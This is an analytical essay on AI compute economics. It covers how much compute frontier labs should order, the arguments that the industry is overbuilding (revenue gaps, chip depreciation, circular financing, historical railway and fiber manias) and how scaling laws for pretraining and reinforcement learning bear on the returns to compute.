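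That third is the lab's cushion, and its size depends on the gross margin. Let *m* be the margin and *t* the planned training share. Each dollar spent on inference brings in 1/(1 − *m*) dollars, so the profit on each dollar of compute is (1 − *t*)/(1 − *m*) − 1. If the forecast is accurate, the lab makes money whenever *m* is larger than *t*, and revenue can fall to (1 − *m*)/(1 − *t*) of the forecast before the lab loses money. With half the compute going to training, revenue can fall to half the forecast at a margin of 75%, but at a margin of 50% any shortfall causes a loss. This is why Amodei said at DealBook that his margins determine how much buffer he has.

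By the same ratios, a lab that expected $1 trillion of revenue would order $667 billion of compute, and would lose $417 billion a year if revenue came to $250 billion. Amodei mentioned $300 billion a year to Dwarkesh Patel as the alternative to $1 trillion. If half of that compute served customers, the lab could support $450 billion of revenue. If demand reached $1 trillion, it would turn away more than half and still make $150 billion. If demand came to $250 billion, it would lose $50 billion, which investors might cover. OpenAI had just raised $110 billion when Patel discussed the labs' finances in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* in March 2026.

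The model leaves out salaries and all other non-compute costs. Epoch AI estimates that compute makes up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies, which implies at least $60 billion of other costs for each $100 billion of compute, more than the $50 billion profit. Those costs probably grow more slowly than compute, so they should matter less as a lab gets larger. Margins may also be better than Amodei assumed. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an August 2026 interview, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 billion a year per gigawatt of inference, on compute that costs $10 billion to $15 billion. He is not related to his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel.

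### Profitable models in an unprofitable company

A lab can forecast well and still lose money while it is scaling up. In another of Amodei's examples, a lab spends $1 billion one year to train a model. The next year the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion over its life. But the lab also spends $10 billion that year to train a successor, so it loses $7 billion for the year.

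If the pattern holds, the successor brings in $40 billion the year after and costs $10 billion to run, while the lab spends $100 billion on a third model and loses $70 billion. The company's loss grows tenfold a year even though each model earns three times its training cost after running costs. The company would break even if the next model cost three times as much to train as the last, and make money if it cost less. If the third model cost only $10 billion, the company would earn $20 billion that year.

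Amodei thinks the scale-up must level off, because compute is growing threefold a year and he expects even an economy transformed by AI to grow by only 10% to 20%. Patel replied that a lab that stopped training new models would be profitable for about two months before its rivals overtook it. Amodei agreed that training the next model is part of the business. A lab's largest expense is therefore always for a model that hasn't earned anything yet. In Amodei's example, if the $10 billion successor failed, the lab would lose five times what the previous model had made.

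### Why not train more?

Patel also asked why training should get only half of the compute. If AI research is going so well, a lab could give training more and accept the loss.

Amodei's answer was that returns to training are logarithmic. Raising the training share from 50% to 70% moves $20 billion of compute but makes the training run only 1.4 times larger. If a tenfold larger run counts as one step of improvement, that is about 0.15 of a step. Even a lab that stopped serving customers would only double its training compute and gain 0.3 of a step. The $20 billion would have brought in $60 billion if used to serve customers, and without that revenue the lab would earn $90 billion on $100 billion of compute. Amodei thinks labs will divide their compute between training and serving customers, because a lab needs customers to raise money for the next year's compute and will soon lose them if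 it trains nothing new.

Sam Altman starts from the same logarithm in *Three Observations* and concludes that spending should keep growing exponentially. He and Amodei differ over how much a step is worth. If 0.15 of a step is worth more than the $60 billion of lost sales, the lab should put more of its compute into training. Patel made this point, saying that even diminishing returns on a genius could be quite high. Mowshowitz rejects Amodei's argument for the same reason and adds that a lab could double its order, give three quarters to its own work and raise capital to cover the loss. In Amodei's numbers, this lab would spend $200 billion, earn $150 billion and have three times as much compute for training. Logarithmic returns are a reason not to take compute away from customers, but a much weaker reason to limit the size of the order.

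According to Dylan Patel, research and training take about 60% of a leading lab's compute, and the share has been rising even as inference has become more profitable. He estimates that only about 10% of the total goes to developing the models the lab releases, while 50% goes to experiments. Anthropic's initial training run for Mythos, one of its strongest models, used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. Extra compute would therefore mostly go to more experiments, and scaling laws can't predict their results the way they predict the performance of a larger training run.

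### Patel's objection

Amodei expects what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners across many fields and runs in very large numbers. He gives it a 90% chance of arriving within ten years and, on a hunch, about a 50% chance of arriving in one to three. Patel asked why someone who believes this would hold back on buying compute. Human wages come to about $50 trillion a year, and Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run such a country. If banks and drug companies were slow to hire the AIs, he argued, the AIs could start their own companies or do AI research. Patel explained in March that he thought Amodei's purchases were inconsistent with his forecasts, and that he had not been urging Anthropic to gamble.

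Amodei's main reply was that revenue lags behind capability because of diffusion, the time AI takes to spread into use. He thinks trillions of dollars in revenue could come one or two years after the geniuses, or at the very most five. COVID vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is easy to set up, but large companies adopt it many months after startups do. Their lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and their executives have to agree on a budget and plan the rollout to thousands of developers.

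Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse for what the models can't yet do. An AI can read a company's files in minutes, he said, and companies go to far more trouble to hire people. Mowshowitz sides with Amodei, although he thinks Amodei predicts too little impact from AI given the capabilities he expects it to have. He points out that most people use very little of what existing models can do. A better model would remove some obstacles, but it would not by itself speed up a budget approval or a clinical trial.

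A lab can consistently believe that the geniuses will probably arrive soon and still order only the compute it could pay for if revenue came late, because AI may spread slowly through the economy. In the slowest case that Amodei finds plausible, revenue reaches the low hundreds of billions by 2028 and trillions by 2030. If the industry earned $300 billion in 2028 and one lab took a third of it, that lab could pay for about $100 billion of compute. Patel's $5 trillion, spread over five years, would cost $1 trillion a year, ten times as much.

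Amodei's second reply was that the compute Patel wants doesn't exist, and that the industry is building it about as fast as his forecast requires. He estimated how much the industry would build each year. Dylan Patel's August estimates start higher and grow more slowly:

| Year | Amodei, February 2026 | Dylan Patel, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 GW | 30 GW |
| 2027 | 30–40 GW | 50 GW |
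| 2028 | about 100 GW | about 70 GW |
| 2029 | about 300 GW | 90–100 GW |

Estimates put the cost of compute at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year, so $1 trillion a year buys 67 to 100 GW, far more than Amodei expected the whole industry to build in 2027. The slower growth in Dylan Patel's estimates looks more likely. Epoch AI notes that the big cloud companies' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year, and since the power drawn per dollar of chips has stayed roughly flat, that is too slow for gigawatts to triple each year. Still, both sets of estimates add up to about 150 GW by the end of 2028, or $1.5 trillion to $2.3 trillion a year, which supports Amodei's view that the industry as a whole is heading for trillions.

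Someone has to order the capacity for 2029 by about 2027, before anyone knows what the revenue will be. If every buyer ordered only enough for its 10th-percentile scenario, the industry would build much less than Amodei predicts. His forecast depends on others taking risks that he won't take. Some of them can afford to because they have other profitable businesses. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amazon alone planned $200 billion of capital spending that year.

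Patel also said that a lab buying $300 billion of compute a year would suffer if a competitor bought $1 trillion. Amodei granted that the competitor would gain something but said it might go bankrupt first. He expects AI to be a market of three or four firms, like cloud computing, because entry is expensive. He cited the Cournot equilibrium, in which a few firms each choose how much to sell, given what the others sell, and all keep some profit.

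The example used earlier for deterrence shows how this works. Two firms that started level would each sell 20 units and earn 400. Three would each sell 15 and earn 225, which still covers the entry cost of 200. Four would each sell 12 and earn only 144, so the fourth firm stays out and the other three remain profitable.

This result assumes that the firms choose at the same time and sell equally good products. If one builds far ahead, it can take most of the market, as in Dixit's model. If one gets a lasting lead in quality, its rivals may lose their margins. Mowshowitz calls Amodei's view a bet against runaway effects. Amodei himself gives some reason to doubt that bet. He estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier, and expected the advantage to keep growing.

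Amodei's reply is convincing against the orders he and Dwarkesh Patel discussed, which ran from $1 trillion a year to $10 trillion in total, because any of them could ruin a lab and nobody could have delivered them on time. It does not settle whether Anthropic should have ordered, say, 50% more than it did. Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel in March that Anthropic had been too conservative and that labs that order late pay more. By then, some labs were renting H100 chips for two to three years at up to $2.40 an hour, when providing one costs about $1.40. Labs that had signed five-year contracts early kept their old prices. In Amodei's model, a lab that paid 50% more for all its compute would spend $150 billion to earn $150 billion, leaving no cushion.

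## The case that the industry is building too much

Altman and Amodei disagree about how much one lab should order, but both expect customers to spend trillions of dollars on AI before long. Critics of the build-out doubt that forecast. Most accept that AI is useful and will improve, but they argue that customers won't pay enough, soon enough, to cover the cost of chips that lose their value within a few years. In their view, investors could lose a great deal even if the technology does most of what its builders hope.

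David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, has argued since 2023 that the industry is building too much, although Sequoia has invested in OpenAI. Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs asked in 2024 what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused the cloud companies of overstating their profits while he was also betting against Nvidia. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from the research firm Gartner that much of the spending may never pay off. Covello's argument has held up worst, because he doubted that AI could do complex work and businesses now pay heavily for coding agents. Cahn's is stronger because it doesn't depend on doubting what the models can do.

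### The revenue gap

Cahn published his best-known calculation in *AI's $600B Question*, a June 2024 article for Sequoia. He started with Nvidia's revenue of about $150 billion a year. He doubled it because chips are only about half the cost of a data center, with energy, buildings and backup generators making up the rest. He then doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could earn a gross margin of 50%, which meant they would need $600 billion a year in revenue.

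He compared this with deliberately generous guesses about revenue, such as $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, and still found about $500 billion missing. The only large AI business he could point to, OpenAI, was earning $3.4 billion a year.

The comparison overstated the gap. The $600 billion is what customers would have to pay over the life of the chips bought in one year, while the revenue estimates were for a single year. Spread over a five-year life, the requirement is $120 billion a year, close to the $100 billion or so that Cahn had allowed. But the industry buys chips every year, and each year's purchases add to the requirement. If spending stayed at the 2024 level for five years, customers would have to pay $600 billion a year.

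Cahn (2026) repeated the calculation in July in *AI's $1.5T Question*. Forecasters expected the biggest cloud companies to spend about $750 billion on data centers in 2026, and doubling that for margin gives $1.5 trillion. Adding his estimates for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which were $200 billion, $600 billion and $840 billion, brings the total since ChatGPT to about $3 trillion.

Spreading each year's requirement over five years gives a figure to compare with annual revenue. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Fortune put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, which is equivalent to $68 billion a year. Their combined revenue is about $120 billion a year. The table assumes data center spending of $1 trillion a year in 2027 and 2028, roughly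 in line with the forecasts in the July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The *Report* notes that analysts had raised their estimate for 2028 from under $600 billion to over $1 trillion in seven months.

| Year | Revenue the build-out needs | OpenAI and Anthropic, if revenue doubles each year | OpenAI and Anthropic, if revenue triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
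| 2026 | $630 billion | $120 billion | $120 billion |
| 2027 | $1.0 trillion | $240 billion | $360 billion |
| 2028 | $1.4 trillion | $480 billion | $1.1 trillion |

The two labs can't pay for the whole build-out by 2028 even if they triple their revenue twice, but they use only about a fifth of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Anthropic had about three quarters as much capacity. A fifth of $630 billion is $126 billion, almost exactly what the two labs earn, so by Cahn's yardstick they are close to paying for their share.

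The other $500 billion has to come from everyone else who uses the chips, and nobody can measure how much of it does. Google and Meta use AI to choose search results, posts and advertisements. If better models raise advertising revenue by 5%, the increase doesn't appear in the accounts as AI revenue. Because AI's contribution is hard to measure, a company can also easily credit AI with growth that would have happened anyway.

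Cahn has changed his tone since 2024. He writes that Anthropic's growth should leave people "in awe", and that AI coding offers a clearer way to earn back the spending than existed when he began. But the revenue he calculates the industry needs has also grown two and a half times in two years. Because both the required revenue and the revenue that might cover it are growing very fast, the conclusion depends on the year of the calculation.

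### How long a chip lasts

The table depends on the assumption that a chip earns money for five years. If chips last only three years, customers have to pay the same amount in less time, and the requirement for 2026 alone rises from $630 billion to about $980 billion.

The lifetime also affects the profits that companies report. A company that buys chips doesn't count the whole price as a cost in that year. It spreads the price over the years it expects to use them, and accountants call each year's portion depreciation. Suppose a cloud company pays $100 billion for chips that bring in $40 billion a year after running costs:

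| Assumed lifetime | Depreciation each year | Reported profit each year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $17 billion | $23 billion |
| 4 years | $25 billion | $15 billion |
| 3 years | $33 billion | $7 billion |
| 2 years | $50 billion | −$10 billion |

The chips and the cash are the same in every row. If the company assumes the chips will last six years and they become worthless after three, it will report $70 billion of profit over those three years and then write off the chips' remaining $50 billion of value, leaving a true profit of $20 billion. Investors who bought shares in the second year, when reported profits were more than three times the true figure, will have paid too much.

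Burry estimated that the cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Their spending is large enough to make that possible. If half of 2026's $750 billion goes on chips, depreciation would be about $63 billion a year over a six-year life and $125 billion a year over a three-year life. The companies also disagree about how long the equipment will last. In early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so quickly, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

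Cahn argued that AI chips could have short useful lives because newer ones do the same work for less. Nvidia's B100 was due to offer 2.5 times the performance of its predecessor, the H100, for 25% more money, which halves the cost of the same work. H100 owners would then have to halve their rents to compete. The argument has not held up so far, since in early 2026 renters were still paying well above cost for H100s, even though the chip was then more than three years old.

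The H100 has held its value because there weren't enough new chips to replace it. Owners keep an old chip running as long as its rent exceeds the cost of electricity and upkeep, as it does in a shortage. In a glut, customers can choose newer chips that do more work per watt, and owners short of power will want to replace the old ones. The Bank of England calls the evidence on chip lifetimes mixed for these reasons. Assuming a six-year life therefore partly means forecasting demand. If demand disappoints, revenue will fall and the chips will also lose value faster than their owners assumed.

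### When suppliers fund their customers

Critics also question how much of the demand is genuine. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which uses the money to buy the supplier's products. The best-known example is Nvidia's letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems.

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of gross profit, and it owns $10 billion of shares in the lab, but it has $3 billion less cash than before. If the lab prospers, the shares may be an excellent investment, but if it fails, the chipmaker has to write off all $10 billion, which cancels the profit it reported and leaves a $3 billion loss.

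The chipmaker's own loss is modest. The greater danger is that the sales could mislead investors and other companies. If investors value the chipmaker at ten times its sales, that $10 billion in sales adds $100 billion to its market value. Other companies may see the sales as a sign of strong demand and order more chips.

Suppliers have long financed their customers, and the practice is mostly respectable. Car companies lend to drivers, and aircraft engine makers help airlines pay for engines. This works when the buyer's own customers will eventually pay it enough to cover the purchase, and when the supplier discloses how much it could lose. It misleads when the supplier's money replaces those customers' payments. One test is how much of its spending the buyer could cover with money from people who have no stake in its suppliers.

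Anthropic does fairly well by this test. Its cloud suppliers own shares in it, but most of its revenue comes from businesses that want to use its models. A lab whose purchases depend on the next investment from its chip supplier would do badly. Most labs are somewhere in between, and a lab that does well can start doing badly within a year if its revenue stalls.

The telecom company Lucent shows how ordinary vendor finance can go wrong. By 2000 it had promised about $8 billion of credit to its customers, many of them young phone companies with little revenue. When investors stopped funding those companies, they stopped buying Lucent's equipment and stopped repaying its loans at the same time. Some carriers went further and swapped rights to use each other's networks, so that both could report sales even though hardly any money had changed hands. There is no public evidence that AI companies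 have made swaps like these.

Circular deals can't explain most of the build-out, because the largest buyers have paid for it with earnings from advertising, software and retail, but that is now changing. Oracle told investors in October that it would limit its upfront spending through vendor financing and customer prepayments, according to *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Oracle's suppliers would lend it part of the price of the equipment, and its customers would pay for capacity before it exists.

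### The cloud companies' debts and the autumn sell-off

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by Stanciuc. Leases that had not yet begun made up $1.3 trillion, and other orders made up $1.9 trillion. Alphabet had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta more than $800 billion. The total equals about four years of spending at the 2026 rate, but some of the leases run for 30 years and some of the money is unrelated to data centers.

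The spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their businesses no longer bring in enough cash to pay for what they build. Oracle's free cash flow turned negative earlier, and the company expects it to turn positive again in 2028. All three can still borrow and are doing so. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) puts the large cloud companies' bond sales at more than $305 billion for the year, over twice the 2025 figure and about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings.

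The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned about this borrowing. It described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that trouble in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to others. It estimated the cloud companies' total exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit as well as existing debt, so the figure measures what the companies might have to pay, not losses that have already occurred.

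Much of the risk lies outside the companies' own balance sheets, in separate companies, much like the one that leases chips to Anthropic, that borrow against the rent a cloud company has promised to pay. Lenders may not know how many other promises the same cloud company has made, or who has guaranteed them. One firm can also be a project's investor, supplier and customer, so it would lose in all three roles if the project failed.

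The Bank also worries about debt that outlives the equipment. In July it noted that most AI debt ran for more than ten years and had paid for buildings, which can also become outdated if they can't house newer chips. JP Morgan expects chips to need more than $2 trillion of funding over the following five years. Few lenders want to make loans as short as a chip's life, so either borrowers will struggle to raise the money or they will still owe it when the chips no longer bring in revenue.

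Even so, the Bank's estimates don't point to a general collapse. In a hypothetical scenario where American shares fell 45% over a year and a half and companies' borrowing costs rose sharply, Britain's output fell by 2.2 percentage points. British banks had survived earlier stress tests with shocks at least as bad. At the end of 2025 the five big companies still owed only 3% of outstanding investment-grade corporate debt in dollars, though their share of new bonds was five times that by May. The November report also said that AI investment had supported growth around the world.

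Investors were already nervous by then. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5% on November 5, leaving it 11.9% below its October 6 record, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Nvidia lost 9.3%. The smaller firms that rent out AI chips had fared worse. CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value since the record, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached its highest level yet, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

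Given its causes, the November fall is weak evidence that the industry is building too much. Interest rates had risen, which makes any long-term investment worth less. Democrats had also just won the midterm elections, and investors feared that new officials would halt data center construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses could put about 30% of the US capacity planned for 2028 at risk. A pause would hurt chipmakers and builders, but it would also make a glut of compute less likely and raise the value of existing data centers.

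The fall on December 4 bears more directly on demand. Nvidia had problems of its own that day, but investors also learned that OpenAI's revenue had barely grown in two months, after a muted response to its latest model. Revenue was running at $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below the target of around $62 billion. The Nasdaq closed at 24,187, about where it had stood a month before. Critics had predicted this kind of revenue shortfall, but it doesn't prove that the whole industry is short of customers, since some of OpenAI's may have gone to Anthropic or Google.

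### Railways and fiber

Critics of the build-out often compare it with two earlier ones, in which investors were right about the technology and lost their money anyway.

The first was in Britain in the 1840s. Early railways were crowded and profitable, and the best paid shareholders about 10% a year. Promoters offered similar returns on new lines, and between 1844 and 1846 Parliament authorized more than 8,000 miles of track, roughly four times what was then open. Spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, roughly 7% of national income. By comparison, $750 billion is between 2% and 3% of the American economy.

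Railway traffic did grow, and revenue doubled from about £6 million in 1845 to £13 million in 1850. But by then the companies had raised about £240 million, and a 10% return on that would have required £24 million of profit, almost twice their revenue. The network had grown more than two and a half times, faster than revenue, partly because several companies had built lines to serve the same towns.

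Railway shareholders lost about two-thirds of their money between the peak of 1845 and 1850. Many had bought their shares for a small deposit and owed the rest whenever the company asked for it, so they had to keep paying for lines after the shares had collapsed. Passengers and businesses gained, as journeys rose from about 70 million in 1850 to more than 300 million in 1870, largely on track that the mania had paid for. In "Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets" (2010), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argues that investors could have seen the shortfall coming because reliable traffic figures were available at the time.

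The second build-out followed the American Telecommunications Act of 1996. Over the next five years, telecom companies invested more than $500 billion, mostly borrowed, in fiber-optic cable, switches and wireless networks. They relied on a widely repeated claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Kerry Coffman and Odlyzko showed in 1998 that traffic was only doubling about once a year. Over four years, traffic would grow about 25,000-fold at the claimed rate, compared with 16-fold if it doubled annually.

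The surplus got worse when engineers learned to send many colors of light down the same strand of glass, which let each cable carry far more than its buyers had planned for. By common estimates, carriers in the early 2000s were using less than 5% of the fiber in the ground. Prices collapsed, and WorldCom and Global Crossing both went bankrupt in 2002. Global Crossing owed about $12 billion, and a Singaporean company later bought a majority of it for $250 million. The new owners could sell capacity cheaply because they had paid so little for it, and companies such as Google, YouTube and Netflix relied on that cheap bandwidth as they grew.

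Suppose a carrier in 1998 believed the claim that traffic was growing twelvefold a year, and built enough fiber for two years of that growth, or about 150 times the traffic of the day. With traffic actually doubling every year, demand would fill the network a little over seven years after the order. The builders were right that the internet would need the fiber, but their lenders wanted interest from the first year, and other companies owned the cables by the time the traffic arrived. Amodei fears that AI labs could make the same kind of timing error.

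Even a builder with good timing can lose to competition. Once a network exists, carrying one more message costs almost nothing, so rival owners with spare capacity cut prices until they barely cover running costs. Cahn thinks this will happen to AI compute because renters can easily switch from one chip owner to another. Railways have some protection because few competitors can copy a route between two cities.

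Two differences weaken the comparison with AI, and they point in opposite directions. First, chips age much faster than railway track or fiber. Fiber that lay unused from 1999 to 2005 still worked as well as new cable. If a new generation of chips arrives every two years and halves the cost of the same work, a chip left idle for four years is worth at most a quarter of its original price. Buildings and power connections would last longer, but whoever bought a failed AI company's machines would get far less than the buyers of Global Crossing did. An AI glut would therefore waste more of the money invested.

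Second, most fiber was unused within a few years, while AI compute was so scarce in 2026 that Anthropic rented a rival's data center. That scarcity is good evidence against a glut in 2026 but much weaker evidence against one in 2028, when the machines that companies are ordering now will start running. Britain's railways were also full in 1845, and their high profits persuaded investors to build too many.

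In *AI in 2026*, Cahn (2025) predicted that many data centers would fall behind schedule while more people took up AI. Such delays might also limit overbuilding by giving demand more time to catch up, although the owners of delayed sites may already be paying interest.

### Why each company keeps building

Companies have good reasons to build too much even if they all know how much the industry is building in total. Suppose two cloud companies share $100 billion a year of customer spending, and extra capacity would cost either of them $25 billion a year. If neither builds, each takes $50 billion. If only one builds, it wins customers who can't get enough compute from the other and takes $80 billion. It keeps $55 billion after paying for the capacity, while its rival gets $20 billion. If both build, they split the market evenly again, and each keeps $25 billion.

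Each company does better by building, whatever the other does. It keeps $55 billion instead of $50 billion if its rival holds back, and $25 billion instead of $20 billion if its rival builds. So both build, and each ends up with half of what it started with. They would gain by agreeing to hold back, but competition law forbids that.

Cahn described the same escalation in "The Game Theory of AI CapEx" (2024). When one of the giants increases its spending, the others feel they have to match it, and each can afford to. Land and power are scarce, so a company that waits may lose the site it wanted to a competitor. The companies also see their spending as insurance for their existing businesses. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. That may well be true for Alphabet.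 It earns most of its money from search advertising, so if there is even a modest chance that AI will replace web search, it should be willing to lose tens of billions to avoid missing the change. But if five companies reason this way, together they will build much more than customers need, unless the danger turns out to be real for all of them.

The example assumes that customers spend a fixed amount. If the extra capacity made AI cheaper and better, and total spending rose to $150 billion as a result, each company would receive $75 billion, pay $25 billion and be as well off as before. If spending rose further, both would gain by building. So the argument that the industry is overbuilding depends on how much new spending the capacity brings in. The cloud companies' decision to build isn't evidence of that amount, because they would build in either case.

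Whether a glut would hurt a frontier lab depends on its contracts. Cahn expects falling compute prices to harm mainly the investors who paid for the data centers and to help the companies that build products on them. A lab that rents for short periods would also benefit, but one that owes fixed payments into the 2030s, as Anthropic does, would keep paying 2026 prices while new competitors rented the same chips for less.

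## Does more compute still buy enough capability?

The critics compare spending with sales but leave out how much models improve as labs spend more. If ten times the compute still produces a much better model, a lab can hope to sell work next year that nobody can buy today. If the new model is only slightly better, the lab has paid ten times as much for it, and customers could get something almost as good elsewhere.

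### What ten times the compute buys

The best measurements come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict each next token in an enormous amount of text. Researchers score its predictions by their "loss", where lower is better. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). At a loss of 1.0, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 37%, compared with about 50% at a loss of 0.7.

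The scaling law for compute is a power law:

loss = *A* × *C*^(−*a*)

Here *C* is the compute used for training, and *A* and *a* are constants that researchers measure. The law is a straight line on a graph where both axes are logarithmic, as Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) put *a* at about 0.05, assuming that a lab enlarges the model and its training data in the best proportion as compute grows. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11%.

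| Compute (first run = 1) | Loss (first run = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 |

To cut the loss to a fraction *r* of its present value, a lab has to multiply its compute by (1/*r*)^20. A 10% cut takes about eight times the compute, wherever the lab starts. If the first training run costs $10 million, cutting the loss by 11% costs an extra $90 million, a second 11% cut costs an extra $900 million, and a third costs an extra $9 billion. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, stressed this figure in "The Scaling Paradox" (2025) and asked why people were so impressed by a relationship that demands so much compute.

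The formula is probably too optimistic for very large runs. No amount of compute would let a model predict every next word of a text, so the loss can't fall below a certain floor. As a model approaches that floor, each further 11% cut in loss takes more than a tenfold increase in compute. Nobody knows how low the floor is, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, counts this among the weaknesses of loss as a measure.

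An 11% cut in the loss can still be worth a great deal, because errors accumulate over a long piece of work. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.8 gives the correct text a probability about 22,000 times as high as a model with a loss of 0.9 does. Customers pay for finished work, and a program that almost runs may be worth nothing to them.

Whether a lab should keep buying depends on how much revenue each tenfold increase in compute brings. Suppose that a lab earns $2 for every dollar it spends on compute, and ignore its other costs:

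| Compute | Revenue per dollar of compute, if each tenfold increase brings 8 times the revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute, if it brings 4 times |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 10 times | $1.60 | $0.80 |
| 100 times | $1.28 | $0.32 |
| 1,000 times | $1.02 | $0.13 |

Returns diminish in both columns, and the scaling law is the same. But the lab's profit peaks at about 450 times today's compute if revenue rises eightfold, and at only 1.6 times if it rises fourfold.

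### The claim that pretraining was ending

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A month later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told a research conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that compute keeps growing while the supply of text doesn't, since there is only one internet. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, charged 30 times as much for its input as for GPT-4o's, and stopped offering it to developers within months.

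OpenAI published the loss of its models in November 2026, so these claims can now be checked. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits the pessimists' view. But the much larger GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. More compute did lower the loss in early 2025, but OpenAI seems to have been unable to serve the resulting model at a price many people would pay. Buyers of compute therefore face the risk that a larger model will follow the scaling law and still fail as a product.

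Models nevertheless improved faster during those years. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on the index and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

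### Why reinforcement learning looked cheap

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Labs used RL to teach models to reason at length before answering, which also let labs improve answers by using more compute for inference.

In "How Well Does RL Scale?" (2025), Ord examined OpenAI's published charts and found that a hundredfold increase in RL training improved test scores about as much as a tenfold increase in the compute a model uses to answer. He estimates that it would take roughly a millionfold increase in RL training to match the gain labs used to get from each new GPT generation, which used about a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the last.

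Scaling RL still looked cheap because labs had started with so little of it. If pretraining uses 100 units of compute and RL uses 1, raising RL to 10 increases the total by only 9%. The next tenfold increase, to 100, nearly doubles the total, and the one after that multiplies it by five and a half. xAI indicated in July 2025 that it had already used about as much compute on RL as on pretraining for Grok 4. On Ord's account, labs had benefited from a one-time gain and would soon face the full cost of scaling RL further.

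Ord's evidence came from a few charts about mathematics and science problems, and labs have improved their methods since. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes RL gains that continued steadily over a long run, with an equal improvement each time compute was multiplied by the same factor. Ord could accept this, since progress still gets expensive if each equal gain takes ten times as much compute. A related worry is that models score better mainly because labs let them use ever more compute per task. Redwood Research argues against this in *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*. A direct test would check whether the cost of running models on a set of tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can finish.

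RL also seems to improve some skills much more than others. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems for which models get five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because labs have not trained for such conditions. If so, a lab can't assume that more RL compute will make its model more valuable for every task, and should ask whether customers pay for the skills it can train.

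*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a February 2026 paper, fits an S-curve to data that others read as exponential growth and attributes the recent gains to the addition of reasoning. It acknowledges that data alone can't rule out either curve. Progress has not slowed since. The nonprofit METR, which measures what AI models can do, estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR thinks AI's own help with research probably caused much of this, but lacks decisive evidence.

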